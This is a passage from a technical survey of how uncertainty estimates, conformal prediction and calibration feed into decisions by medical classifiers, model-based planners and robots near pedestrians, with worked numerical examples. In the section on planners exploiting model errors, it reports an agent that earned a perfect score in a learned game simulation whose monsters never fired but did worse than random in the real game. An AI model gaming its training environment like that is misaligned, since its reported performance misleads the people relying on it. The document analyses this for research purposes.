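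Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and accepts a 10% error rate. Then k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the hospital uses the 90th smallest score as its threshold. If that score is 0.72, the prediction set for a new patient contains every diagnosis to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.28. A patient with pneumonia at 45%, heart failure at 35% and bronchitis at 20% gets the set {pneumonia, heart failure}. A patient with pneumonia at 90% gets pneumonia alone. If the network gives four diagnoses probabilities of 27%, 25%, 25% and 23%, the set is empty, even though this is the most uncertain case. Engineers often add the top answer to an empty set, which cannot lower coverage.

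The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new patient's true diagnosis is not yet known, but it also has a score. Under exchangeability, and ignoring ties, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 calibration scores. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the 90th-lowest calibration score, so the prediction set contains the true diagnosis with 90% probability.

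This argument doesn't depend on any property of the network, so it holds even if the network is inaccurate. It needs calibration cases that the network has not trained on, since scores on training cases would be artificially low. It fails if new patients differ systematically from the calibration cases, which a later section covers.

The n + 1 in step 3 means that a smaller allowed error rate requires more calibration cases. With 99 cases and an allowed error rate of 1%, k is 99, so q is the largest score in the calibration set. With 98 cases, k exceeds the number of scores and the method must output every possible answer. A useful guarantee of at most 1 error in 1,000 needs at least 999 calibration cases.

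For continuous outcomes, the score can be the size of the error divided by the model's uncertainty estimate, which could come from an ensemble or dropout. The prediction interval is then the forecast plus or minus q times that estimate. For the insulin system above, q at a 10% error rate would be about 4.9, because the true standard deviation is three times the stated one. The interval around its forecast of 110 would run from about 61 to 159, which includes hypoglycaemic values.

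Angelopoulos and Bates usually prefer to train the model to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles and then use conformal prediction to move both outwards or inwards by a fixed amount. A standard deviation may not have a consistent relation to the quantiles, so scaling it up can give intervals that are too wide for some patients and too narrow for others.

### Limits of the coverage guarantee

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, coverage is still 90%, which satisfies the guarantee. The same could happen with a robot whose sets always contain the truth in tidy kitchens but never in cluttered ones. Without further assumptions, no method can use a finite sample to guarantee 90% coverage for every patient or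 scene.

Engineers can get a guarantee for groups they name in advance by calibrating each group separately. Each group then needs its own calibration cases, and the guarantee is still an average within the group. Coverage can also vary with the size of the prediction set. If it were 82% for sets with one answer and 98% for sets with several, an agent that acts only on single answers, such as a robot that asks for help when the set has several, would be wrong more often than its designers intended.

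Coverage also does not show that the model predicts well. If the scores were random noise, a classifier with four possible diagnoses would still reach 90% coverage by including an average of 3.6 diagnoses in each set. Set size shows how informative the scores are, so coverage means little when reported without it.

The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, whereas a hospital usually has only one. Its actual coverage depends on whether its 99 cases happened to be easy or hard. Vovk showed that, when scores have no ties, this coverage follows a beta distribution, which has parameters 90 and 10 in this example. The mean is 90%, but coverage has a 46% chance of being below 90% and about a 6% chance of being below 85%.

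The hospital can use the same distribution to get a stronger guarantee for the calibration set it has. If it takes the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, the chance that its actual coverage is at least 90% rises from 54% to 97%, but the confidence threshold falls and the sets get larger. The hospital can also collect more data. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. This version of the guarantee is the relevant one for a system that will treat thousands of patients or run in thousands of homes after one calibration.

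### Calibration for particular decisions

If forecasts are fully calibrated, an agent that wants the best average result can treat them as true, because no other rule based on the forecasts alone does better. However, full calibration is very hard to check when there are many classes. With seven possible skin conditions and probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 8,008 possible forecasts, and checking each one would require enough patients who received that forecast.

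Engineers therefore often check only the top answer. Suppose the forecast for a group of patients is 60% mole, 30% harmless keratosis and 10% melanoma, and the true rates are 60%, 10% and 30%. The top answer is calibrated, but melanoma is three times as common as forecast.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a requirement between these two, called decision calibration. It applies to everyone who uses the forecasts to choose among at most K actions. Each user has a loss function ℓ, which gives the harm of each action under each outcome, and a decision rule δ, which picks an action from the forecast p. Forecasts are decision-calibrated if

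average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p)) = average of ℓ(Y, δ(p)),

where Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the forecast and Y is the real one. The equation must hold for every such loss function and for every rule that is optimal under one of them. Two benefits follow. A hospital that picks the action with the lowest predicted loss could not do better by using a rule designed for someone else's losses, and it knows its average loss in advance. Calibration of the top answer turns out to be a special case: it is enough for a user who either names a diagnosis or says "I don't know" at a fixed cost.

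A decision rule with K actions divides all possible forecasts into K regions, one per action. The correction algorithm finds the division in which average forecasts differ most from actual frequencies, adds each region's difference to the forecasts in that region, and repeats until the remaining differences are small. The number of cases required grows only polynomially with the number of actions and classes, while full calibration can require exponentially many.

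Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, using a network that was about 90% accurate. In an example where a hospital chose whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss before the correction and almost matched it afterwards. With three actions and 500 randomly generated loss functions, about five rounds of correction narrowed the gap between predicted and actual loss but reduced the actual loss only slightly. The correction would therefore mainly help a hospital predict harm more accurately, and would do little to reduce it. Random loss functions also represent clinical priorities poorly.

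Finding the worst division can be slow. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) showed that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in the case of two actions. Zhao and colleagues use an approximate search, which still helped somewhat on a set of everyday photographs with 1,000 classes. They also warn that the hospital cannot give any individual patient the same assurance it receives.

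### Prediction sets for cautious agents

All of this assumes an agent that maximises its average result. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) covers an agent that wants to avoid bad results and so maximises its value at risk, the utility it reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − α.

They argue that prediction sets are the right basis for this agent's decisions. If the agent knows only the set and its coverage, and α is below one half, its best policy is the max-min rule. Under this rule, the agent finds each action's worst result among the answers in the set and chooses the action whose worst result is best. They also prove that, if the sets are designed for the agent's utilities, this rule does as well as the best policy that uses the full probabilities. The proof uses an averaged form of value at risk, in which the 1 − α is taken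 over all patients.

Their medical experiment used chest X-rays with four labels and the following utilities, which they drew up with AI assistance.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If a patient has a 70% probability of being normal, 25% of having COVID-19 and 5% of having pneumonia, no action has the highest expected utility, 7.0, compared with 5.15 for more tests. If the prediction set is {normal, COVID-19}, the lowest utility across the set is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for more tests. The max-min rule selects the action whose lowest utility is highest, which here is more tests.

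On the test images, an agent that maximised expected utility from calibrated forecasts chose no action for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. Kiyani and colleagues built sets tailored to the utilities and applied the max-min rule with α at 2%. This reduced the share of COVID-19 patients given no action to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. Their sets also led to higher average utility than three standard kinds of conformal set.

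The result depends heavily on the table. If the only alternatives are normal and COVID-19, no action has a higher expected utility than tests until the chance of COVID-19 passes 43%. A hospital that considered a missed case much worse could score it at −50 instead of 0, and the threshold would drop to 9%. An agent that maximised expected utility would then order many more tests. The experiment shows that the max-min rule is more cautious for a given table, but a designer can also make an agent cautious by changing the table.

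The max-min rule can also be less cautious than it looks, because coverage is averaged over patients. If 30% of a clinic's patients had the 70/25/5 forecast above and the rest were certainly normal, sets containing only "normal" would cover 91% of patients. With α at 10%, both standard conformal prediction and the tailored method would output those sets, and the agent would take no action for anyone, including every patient with COVID-19. Even a utility of −1,000 for missing COVID-19 would not change this, because outcomes outside the set do not affect the agent's choice.

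Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that average guarantees may not be enough, and suggest guarantees within each patient group, each true condition or each recommended action. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) studies the last of these. A guarantee for each action would help a doctor who wants to know how reliable a "no action" recommendation is, but it wouldn't fix the clinic example, where everyone receives the same recommendation. A guarantee for each true condition would fix it, because it would rule out the zero coverage among COVID-19 patients there.

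*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) accounts for the severity of errors by minimising the worst-case expected loss. For one patient and a set with 90% coverage, the worst case puts 90% of the probability on the worst diagnosis inside the set and 10% on the worst diagnosis inside or outside it. Suppose the set is {normal}, and taking no action has a utility of 10 if the patient is normal and −100 if the patient has COVID-19. Taking no action then has a worst-case expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, compared with 4 for ordering more tests, so the agent orders tests.

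A set also leaves out information a doctor may want. The set {Normal, COVID-19} could stand for probabilities of 90% and 10% or of 50% and 50%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that conformal sets give no quantitative assessment of risk, which is why they fit a worst-case rule better than an average-case one. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) proves that the best value-at-risk action for a single case is the max-min action for a suitably chosen set, but this result assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities. An agent with well-calibrated probabilities should probably keep them and derive sets when it needs a cautious rule, since it cannot recover the probabilities from a set.

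For agents that treat patients or move objects, the largest gap is that the X-ray theory assumes the action does not affect the outcome being predicted. A doctor's decision does not change whether a patient has pneumonia, but an insulin dose changes the glucose level that the interval is supposed to contain. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) explains how this changes what the sets should cover and how to construct them. Earlier methods mostly guarantee coverage separately for each possible action, while the goal of this paper is to connect coverage to the quality of the decision. The data are also harder to get, because hospital records include outcomes only for the doses patients received.

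## Planning with a probabilistic model of the world

An agent needs a prediction for each action it might take, because its actions change what happens next. In model-based reinforcement learning, the transition model makes these predictions, and the agent uses them to try out actions in simulation before taking one.

### The planning loop

Chua and colleagues use a typical version of the loop:

1. Run the robot with random actions for one trial and record every state, action and next state.
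2. Fit the transition model to all the records so far.
3. From the current state, simulate many candidate sequences of actions and add up the rewards that the model predicts for each.
4. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, record what happens, and repeat step 3 from the new state.
5. When the trial ends, go back to step 2.

Control engineers call steps 3 and 4 model predictive control. Looking several steps ahead lets the agent accept a lower reward now for a higher one later, and replanning after every action keeps it from following a plan that has already gone wrong. Chua and colleagues search for good action sequences with the cross-entropy method, which draws sequences at random, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats.

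### How a planner exploits errors in its model

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, warns that a learned model's errors are particularly harmful inside an optimiser. A search for the highest predicted reward favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans are equally good, and the model's errors in predicting their rewards are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model will overrate the plan it ranks highest by about 3.2 on average. With ten candidates the figure is about 1.5, so searching more plans increases the expected overestimate.

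*World Models* (2018) describes an extreme case. An agent was trained to dodge fireballs inside a learned simulation of a video game, with a temperature setting that controlled how random the simulation was. At a very low temperature, the simulation was almost deterministic, and its monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent got a perfect score of 2,100 in the simulation most of the time, but did worse than random play in the actual game. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the same work, notes that the agent could also read the simulation's internal state, which probably made loopholes easier to find.

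Raising the temperature made the simulation harder to exploit, but too much randomness kept the agent from learning anything. The same temperature applied to the whole simulation, even though a model is usually more reliable in some situations than in others. A probabilistic transition model can instead give a different uncertainty for each state and action.

### Two planners from 2018

Chua and colleagues use an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. Each network trains on its own random resample of the records. The planner simulates each candidate sequence 20 times, spreading the simulations over the five networks, and averages the rewards.

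Suppose a robot arm can pass a glass through a wide gap or a narrow one. All five networks predict a reward of 10 for the wide gap. For the narrow gap, four predict 14 and the fifth predicts a collision and a reward of −20. A planner with only one of these networks would probably choose the narrow gap. The ensemble's average for the narrow gap is 7.2, so a planner that uses the ensemble chooses the wide one. This planner compares only the averages and adds no separate penalty for disagreement. If the fifth network had predicted 0 instead of −20, the average would be 11.2 and the arm would go through the narrow gap.

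A simulated run can use one network throughout or switch networks at random at every step. Suppose a walking robot has two networks, one of which predicts a 0% chance of slipping at each step and the other 20%. Over ten steps, both methods predict one slip on average, but the chance of three or more slips is 7% if each run switches networks and 16% if it stays with one. Staying with one network better represents ignorance about something fixed, such as whether the floor is icy. Chua and colleagues found that the choice of method made only a minor difference to reward, possibly because reward depended mostly on averages, whereas a limit on the risk of falling would depend on the rarer bad runs.

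The type of model mattered more. The ensemble of variance-predicting networks did best on every simulated task except the simplest, cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole. A single variance-predicting network and an ensemble of networks with single-number forecasts came close behind, and a single network with single-number forecasts did worst. On each of four tasks, the full system matched the final performance of Proximal Policy Optimization, a leading method that learns without a transition model, in fewer than 100 trials. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's variance predictions are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs and can disrupt planning.

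Buckman and colleagues use uncertainty to decide how far ahead to trust the transition model. Their agent learns a policy using a value function Q, which estimates the total future reward from a given state and action. The usual training target for Q is the reward just received plus Q's estimate for the next state. The agent can instead simulate several more steps and add the predicted rewards to Q's estimate for the final state. A longer simulation relies less on Q and more on the transition model.

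For every simulation length i from 0 to H, the agent combines four transition models, four reward models and four Q networks, which gives 64 estimates. It computes their mean Tᵢ and variance σᵢ², and uses the target

Σ (Tᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ (1/σᵢ²).

Suppose three lengths give means of 10, 12 and 20 with variances of 4, 1 and 25. The plain average is 14, but the weighted target is about 11.9 because the estimate of 20 varies most across the networks and so gets the least weight.

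In a toy problem with a chain of 100 states, Buckman and colleagues made the model jump to a random state 10% of the time. With a fixed simulation length, the value estimates diverged. The uncertainty-weighted version reached the correct values twice as fast as model-free learning. On a simulated humanoid, versions with the same ensembles but equal or fixed weights improved quickly at first, then fell behind the model-free method. The uncertainty-weighted version learned faster than the model-free method and reached a higher score. This is good evidence that the gain came from the uncertainty estimates and not just from the extra networks, although the researchers ran each version only twice.

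The result does not show that the estimates were calibrated. The weights depend only on the relative sizes of the variances, so the target would be the same if every variance were ten times too small. The weights also don't account for any error that all the networks share. Buckman and colleagues report finding no reliable way to estimate this bias, so they left it out.

### Adding calibration to the loop

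Malik and colleagues recalibrate the transition model each time the agent has collected new records. The agent fits the model to part of its data, uses the rest for quantile recalibration, and then plans with the corrected model. The method works with any probabilistic model and needs little extra computation, but the model cannot train on the records used for recalibration.

They first tested recalibration on contextual bandits, which are decision problems with a single step. The agent sees a description of a case, picks one of several options and receives a reward. It never finds out what the other options would have paid, so it must sometimes try one that it is unsure about. An algorithm called LinUCB predicts each option's reward with a linear model and picks the option with the highest value of

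predicted reward + α × standard deviation,

where α sets how strongly the agent favours uncertain options. If the standard deviation for a good option is too small, the agent may never try it. The table gives total rewards over 2,000 cases, averaged over ten trials.

| Data set | LinUCB | LinUCB with recalibration | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,232 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176 | 1,175 | 1,202 |
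| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

Recalibration made no meaningful difference on the synthetic data, which satisfy the linear model's assumptions and so left little to correct. It helped on all four real data sets, though on Mushroom the margins of error overlap. On Census it almost tripled the reward, but only to half the best possible. Malik and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the linear model, which is too simple for these tasks.

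The second test concerned perishable stock. Each day, an agent decided how much of each of 100 products to order for a shop, using sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A network with dropout forecast demand for the next five days. The planner simulated 5,000 random order sequences and placed the first order from the best sequence. The penalty was one point for each unit wasted and one for each unit of unmet demand. The test also included, for comparison, a simple rule that kept stock at 1.5 times expected demand.

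| | Calibrated planner | Uncalibrated planner | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Units of unmet demand | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total penalty | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

Calibration lowered the penalty from 20,506 to 16,793, or about 18%. The text of Malik and colleagues' paper gives the improvement as 14%, and the published conference version contains the same discrepancy. The calibrated planner gained by ordering more, which more than doubled the number of wasted units but reduced unmet demand by 46%. The simple rule was a weak baseline because it wasted more units than it fell short by, and a factor below 1.5 might have done better.

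The third test added a recalibration layer for each state variable to the ensemble planner of Chua and colleagues. The calibrated version did at least as well as the original on three simulated control tasks. It improved most on HalfCheetah, the running task, where it came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 time steps. Malik and colleagues report that this took 50% fewer samples than the previous best method needed. They defined the best known reward as the final reward of Soft Actor-Critic, a method that has no transition model and needs far more experience.

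On cartpole, the corrected forecasts were both narrower and better calibrated, especially in the early trials. This suggests that the ensemble had been too uncertain there, whereas uncorrected networks are usually too confident. An underconfident planner also makes mistakes, because it gives too much weight to unlikely failures.

### What the theorem guarantees

Malik and colleagues support the method by proving that, in a Markov decision process with discrete states, a policy has the same value under a calibrated transition model as under the true dynamics. The proof uses the lemma that any average over next states is correct under a calibrated model, because the model predicts each next state exactly as often as it occurs.

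The theorem is correct, but it covers less than a planner needs. It concerns a policy's value averaged over the states the policy visits in the long run, and it requires a model calibrated on the states and actions that policy produces. An engineer with data from that policy could find this average value without a transition model. The long-run distribution of states is the same before and after each step, so the average value V satisfies V = r̄ + γV, where r̄ is the average reward per step and γ is the discount factor. Therefore, V = r̄/(1 − γ).

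A planner has to compare the policy that produced the agent's records with others that the agent has not run. Suppose a robot can move a glass quickly, with a 9% risk of breaking it, or slowly, with a 1% risk. Its records contain both actions equally often, and its model predicts a 5% risk for each. The model is calibrated, since 5% of the glasses broke, and it predicts the right value for a policy that picks between the actions at random. But the robot can't use it to tell which action is safer. If the robot loses 100 points for a broken glass and earns a bonus of 3 for speed, the model predicts −2 for the fast action and −5 for the slow one. The true values are −6 and −1, so the robot chooses the fast action when the slow one is better.

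Recalibrating on new data may not help. The robot now always moves quickly and breaks 9% of the glasses. The recalibration function takes only the forecast as input, not the action, so it changes 5% to 9% for both speeds. The model then correctly predicts −6 for the robot's current policy, as the theorem guarantees. It also predicts −9 for moving slowly, so the robot never tries it.

| Model | Risk, slow | Risk, fast | Predicted value, slow | Predicted value, fast | Choice | True value of choice |
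|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 1% | 9% | −1 | −6 | Slow | −1 |
| Calibrated on equal use of both | 5% | 5% | −5 | −2 | Fast | −6 |
| Recalibrated on fast moves only | 9% | 9% | −9 | −6 | Fast | −6 |
| Risks doubled | 2% | 18% | −2 | −15 | Slow | −1 |
| Risks divided by ten | 0.1% | 0.9% | −0.1 | 2.1 | Fast | −6 |

Malik and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that a good model must be sharp as well as calibrated. Their loop also refits the transition model itself, which could learn to separate the two actions as long as the records include both. So the example shows a limit of recalibration, but a well-trained model with varied data may avoid the problem.

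The last two rows of the table illustrate their earlier admission that uncalibrated forecasts may be good enough if they correctly rank the agent's actions by expected reward. The agent still chooses correctly when its model doubles the risks. When the model divides the risks by ten, it still ranks the two risks correctly, but its estimates are so small that the bonus for speed outweighs them.

Malik and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that they recalibrated each state variable separately, because doing so jointly would be computationally intractable without approximations. If a robot has ten state variables with independent errors, and each falls inside its 90% interval 90% of the time, all ten do so only 35% of the time. A collision usually depends on several variables at once, such as the position of each joint, so calibrating each one separately does not give the right probability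 of a collision.

### Planning beyond the calibration data

The held-out records come from states that earlier plans reached. The planner chooses a new plan because its predicted reward is higher than theirs, and that plan may lead to unfamiliar states, where the correction based on those records no longer applies. Some agents seek out such states. Plan2Explore, which the survey *World Models* (2026) describes, rewards an agent for reaching states where its ensemble's predictions disagree, so that it learns a model it can adapt quickly to new tasks.

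Malik and colleagues recalibrate the model after every trial, so they correct its uncertainty about new states only after the agent has visited them. This is good enough in a simulator, where a fall does no harm, but it is too late to help a patient who has already received an unusual dose.

*Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2021) addresses a similar problem, finding the best settings for an expensive experiment. To avoid permanently setting aside scarce data, its method leaves out one point at a time, trains the model on the others and forecasts the missing point. It then fits the correction to all of these forecasts. However, the left-out points all come from settings already tried, and the next experiment may be far from all of them.

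The bandit, stock and control experiments, like those of 2018, measured reward and data use but not safety. In their learning curves, Chua and colleagues and Malik and colleagues plot the highest reward reached so far, averaged over ten runs. Such a curve can never fall, so it does not show when a robot crashed during a trial.

### World models for robots in 2025 and 2026

Recent robotics work includes other ways to keep a planner from exploiting its model. When a robot's usual policy is failing, *Back on Track* (2026) plans corrections to return the robot to a state from which that policy can finish the task. Its world model is small enough to run while the robot moves, and it predicts a single next state rather than a distribution. During training, the model predicts from its own earlier predictions, over runs that lengthen from 1 step to 16, so that it learns to handle its own errors.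 The planner's search favours action sequences like those in the collected data. This reduces exploitation of the model but doesn't eliminate it, and the planner still has no probability of failure to weigh against a benefit.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) argues that real robots learning from recorded data should use uncertainty estimates. However, a model's uncertainty estimates can be uncalibrated, as they were in the 2018 planners.

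*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) addresses unfamiliar places. Its method starts with an approximate model of a robot's movement and aims to find regions that contain the robot's next state at a chosen rate. These regions should be as small as possible, and larger only where the model is less certain. The method assumes that the robot moves the same way on the same surface everywhere, so that ice is equally slippery on every map. If so, calibration data from one place can apply in another, even if the original model never trained on such conditions. The assumption would fail if two patches of ice looked the same but only one was wet.

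*CAPEX* (2026) calibrates a plan with the robot's own successes and failures. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, proposes a series of waypoints. For each one, it outputs a confidence that the robot will reach it without stalling or stopping on contact, given that it reached the previous ones. A logistic function then corrects that confidence. Unlike the recalibration function in the glass example, this function also takes in details of the current motion, the state of the gripper and the waypoint's place in the plan, so it could learn to assign different risks to a fast and a slow movement that have the same uncorrected confidence.

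The robot follows the plan until it comes to a waypoint whose corrected probability is below a fixed threshold, then takes a new observation and replans. With a threshold of 80% and probabilities of 95%, 90%, 70% and 90%, it would carry out two waypoints before observing again. The threshold applies to each waypoint separately, so a plan of ten waypoints at 85% each would pass, although the robot would have only a 20% chance of reaching all ten. The robot also carries out the first waypoint of every plan, however low its probability, so it always moves and gets a new outcome to learn from.

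## Keeping a robot within safety limits

Since a planner that maximises average reward may accept a high risk of a collision, engineers can add a chance constraint, which requires the probability of an unsafe event to stay below a limit δ. The planner then picks the best plan that meets the limit. For a robot moving among pedestrians for T time steps, a typical constraint is

P( c(xₜ, Yₜ) ≥ 0 for every t from 1 to T ) ≥ 1 − δ,

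where xₜ is the robot's position, Yₜ is the pedestrians' positions, and c is the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus the smallest distance allowed.

### Turning a probability into a distance

The planner doesn't know where people will walk, so it usually converts the accepted probability of coming too close into a safety margin. Suppose the error in its forecast of a pedestrian's position, measured along the line to the robot, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The designer accepts a 2.5% chance that the pedestrian comes closer than the minimum distance. A bell curve has 2.5% of its area beyond 1.96 standard deviations on one side, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.2 m, or about 0.39 m. The robot stays at least the minimum distance plus 0.39 m from the predicted position.

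If the true standard deviation is 0.4 m, the margin is only 0.98 standard deviations, and the risk is about 16%.

The limit usually applies to a whole task, so the planner has to divide it among the steps. The chance of at least one violation is no more than the sum of the chances at each step (the union bound, or Boole's inequality). A 5% limit split evenly over 50 steps therefore allows 0.1% per step, which requires a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, or 0.62 m.

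Miscalibration matters more at this stricter limit. If the true standard deviation is 0.4 m, the risk per step is about 6%, or 60 times the allowed amount. If the errors are independent, the robot would break the limit at least once in about 96% of tasks.

The union bound holds however the errors are related, but it can make the margin larger than necessary. If the errors are independent, the total risk is 4.9%, almost the full allowance. In practice, errors at successive steps are related, because a pedestrian who has drifted left of the forecast at one step is usually still left of it at the next. In the extreme case where all 50 violations happen together or not at all, the total risk is only 0.1%, and a margin of 0.33 m would have been enough.

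### Certified safe regions

Another approach, used by Berkenkamp and colleagues in 2017, is to work out which states are safe before the robot enters them. Their method uses a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the training data, and a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the robot is from a safe resting state, as energy does for a swinging pendulum. For each state, the method checks that V would fall at the next step even in the worst case within the model's confidence interval.

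Suppose V is 1.0 now and the model predicts 0.8 for the next step. If the interval is ±0.15, the worst case is 0.95, so the state passes. If it is ±0.3, V could rise to 1.1, so the state fails. The certified region contains all states with V below some level, and every one of them must pass. The robot collects data inside this region, which narrows the intervals and can let the region grow. In a simulated test, this method improved a neural-network policy for balancing a pendulum without the pendulum ever falling.

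The guarantee requires a starting controller that is already safe in some small region. It also requires the confidence intervals to hold at every state at once, which depends on the engineer's assumed similarity function and noise level. Checking every state becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum's angle and speed give 10,000 states, while the angles and speeds of a six-joint arm give 10²⁴. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) say in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* that model-based safety methods generally make strict assumptions, such as linear dynamics.

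### Caution in unfamiliar situations

A robot can also respond to uncertainty gradually, by slowing down or keeping further away. Zhang and colleagues cite 2017 work by Kahn and colleagues, who trained a collision predictor for robot navigation that favours safe, low-speed collisions over fast ones.

An ensemble can make such a robot slow down where its networks' estimates differ. Suppose five networks estimate the risk of a collision in a corridor. In a familiar corridor, they all give 10%. In an unfamiliar one, four give 2% and the fifth gives 42%, so the average is still 10% but the standard deviation is 16 percentage points. A planner that adds one standard deviation to the average would use a risk of 10% in the familiar corridor and 26% in the unfamiliar one. Suppose the planner scores each speed by adding 1 point per metre per second and subtracting 5 × risk × speed², because the energy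 of an impact grows with the square of the speed. The best speed is then 1 metre per second in the familiar corridor and about 0.4 in the unfamiliar one.

This method doesn't keep the collision probability below any set limit. The designer chooses how much weight to give disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues train the ensemble specifically to be uncertain about new settings. Their agent first trains in many simulated versions of a task, where failures are harmless. The ensemble has no information about which version the agent is in, so its predictions spread out to cover the differences between versions. The agent then moves to a new version and plans cautiously while it updates the model.

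They tested two kinds of caution. The first scores each plan by the average of the worst half of its simulated outcomes. In the earlier example, a robot arm passing a glass could take a narrow gap, for which four networks predicted a reward of 14 and the fifth predicted 0, or a wide gap worth 10. An ordinary planner preferred the narrow gap. With 20 simulations spread evenly over the networks, the worst ten outcomes for the narrow gap are four 0s and six 14s. Their average is 8.4, so the cautious planner chooses the wide gap.

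The second kind trains another ensemble to predict catastrophic states and subtracts a penalty proportional to their predicted probability. It needs training data in which these states are labeled.

The penalty worked better in the experiments, which were all simulated. In a driving task, the agent practised with cars 0.05 to 0.1 units wide and then had to take a corner with wider ones. At a width of 0.2, only the agent with the penalty completed the turn, while the other methods touched the edge of the road in nearly every attempt. On a half-cheetah with a disabled joint, the agent with the penalty reached a reward of about 1,400 after ten attempts and had the fewest catastrophes. The same planner without caution reached nearly 1,200, and the worst-half version reached 750.

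The method has limits when the new setting is very different from the practice versions. In the pole-balancing task, the agent practised with pole lengths of 0.4 to 0.8. At lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed in every attempt, and caution only delayed the failure.

### Conformal regions around pedestrians

The margins above assume a bell curve, which pedestrians' movements may not follow. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) avoids this assumption by basing the margin on prediction errors in held-out cases.

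1. Train a network to predict pedestrians' paths.
2. On held-out paths, measure the error of each prediction at each number of steps ahead.
3. Divide the limit δ by the number of steps T, and use conformal prediction to find an error radius that holds with probability 1 − δ/T at each step.
4. Plan a path that keeps the required distance from every circle of this radius, and replan after each action.

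The first simulation had three pedestrians, 20 steps and a 5% limit on the chance of any prediction falling outside its radius, which allows 0.25% per step. With 2,000 calibration paths, each radius is the 1,996th smallest error at that step. All the predictions stayed within their radii on 498 of 500 test paths (99.6%), although the method guaranteed only 95%. The difference suggests how much extra margin the union bound can add.

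In the second simulation, a self-driving car crossed a junction with four pedestrians. It broke the distance limit in 1 of 100 runs, which is below the 5% risk limit, but the theorem doesn't fully account for this result. Each run lasted 60 planning steps, but the researchers had too few calibration paths to divide the 5% by 60, so they divided it by 30. Over 60 steps, the union bound therefore allows a 10% risk. They also used the smallest radius they found for each number of steps ahead, and let the planner relax the distance limit so that it could always find a solution.

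Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, score each held-out path by its largest error at any step, so they don't need to divide the limit across steps. A single radius then covers the whole path with 95% probability. For 20 steps, this reduces the minimum number of calibration paths from 399 to 19. The drawback is that the same radius applies even to the next step, where forecasts are most accurate.

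The main concern is that pedestrians react to the robot. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't change how people move, and say this is approximately true of a car that drives conservatively. But if the car uses the resulting forecasts to drive faster, people may hesitate or step back, and the calibration data no longer describe how they move. Collecting new data doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the safety radius around each predicted position, which changes the robot's plan and therefore people's behaviour again.

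Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with a radius large enough to be safe, run the resulting plan many times and recalibrate the radius. Before changing the plan, they enlarge the radius to allow for how much the change could affect pedestrians. Suppose the recalibrated radius is 1.2 m, and a pedestrian's path shifts by at most 0.4 m for every 1 m/s² change in the car's acceleration. If the new plan changes the acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s², the new radius is 1.4 m. The method needs a bound on how strongly people react, which is hard to obtain. It also fixes all the car's actions at the start of each run, so the car can't respond to what its sensors detect during the run.

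Other methods adjust the radius while the robot is moving. A typical rule for a 10% error rate might widen the radius by 9 cm each time a pedestrian ends up outside it and narrow it by 1 cm each time one stays inside. The radius then holds steady when one forecast in ten misses. This lets the robot adapt to a new crowd, but it controls only the long-run error rate. The radius also widens only after someone has gone outside it.

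A circle also wastes space if forecasts are worse in one direction than another. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 m along a pedestrian's path and 0.1 m across it. A circle needs an area of 1.4 m² to contain 90% of the outcomes, while an ellipse needs only 0.58 m². In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) learn the shape of the ellipse from recent errors and adjust its size with a similar rule.

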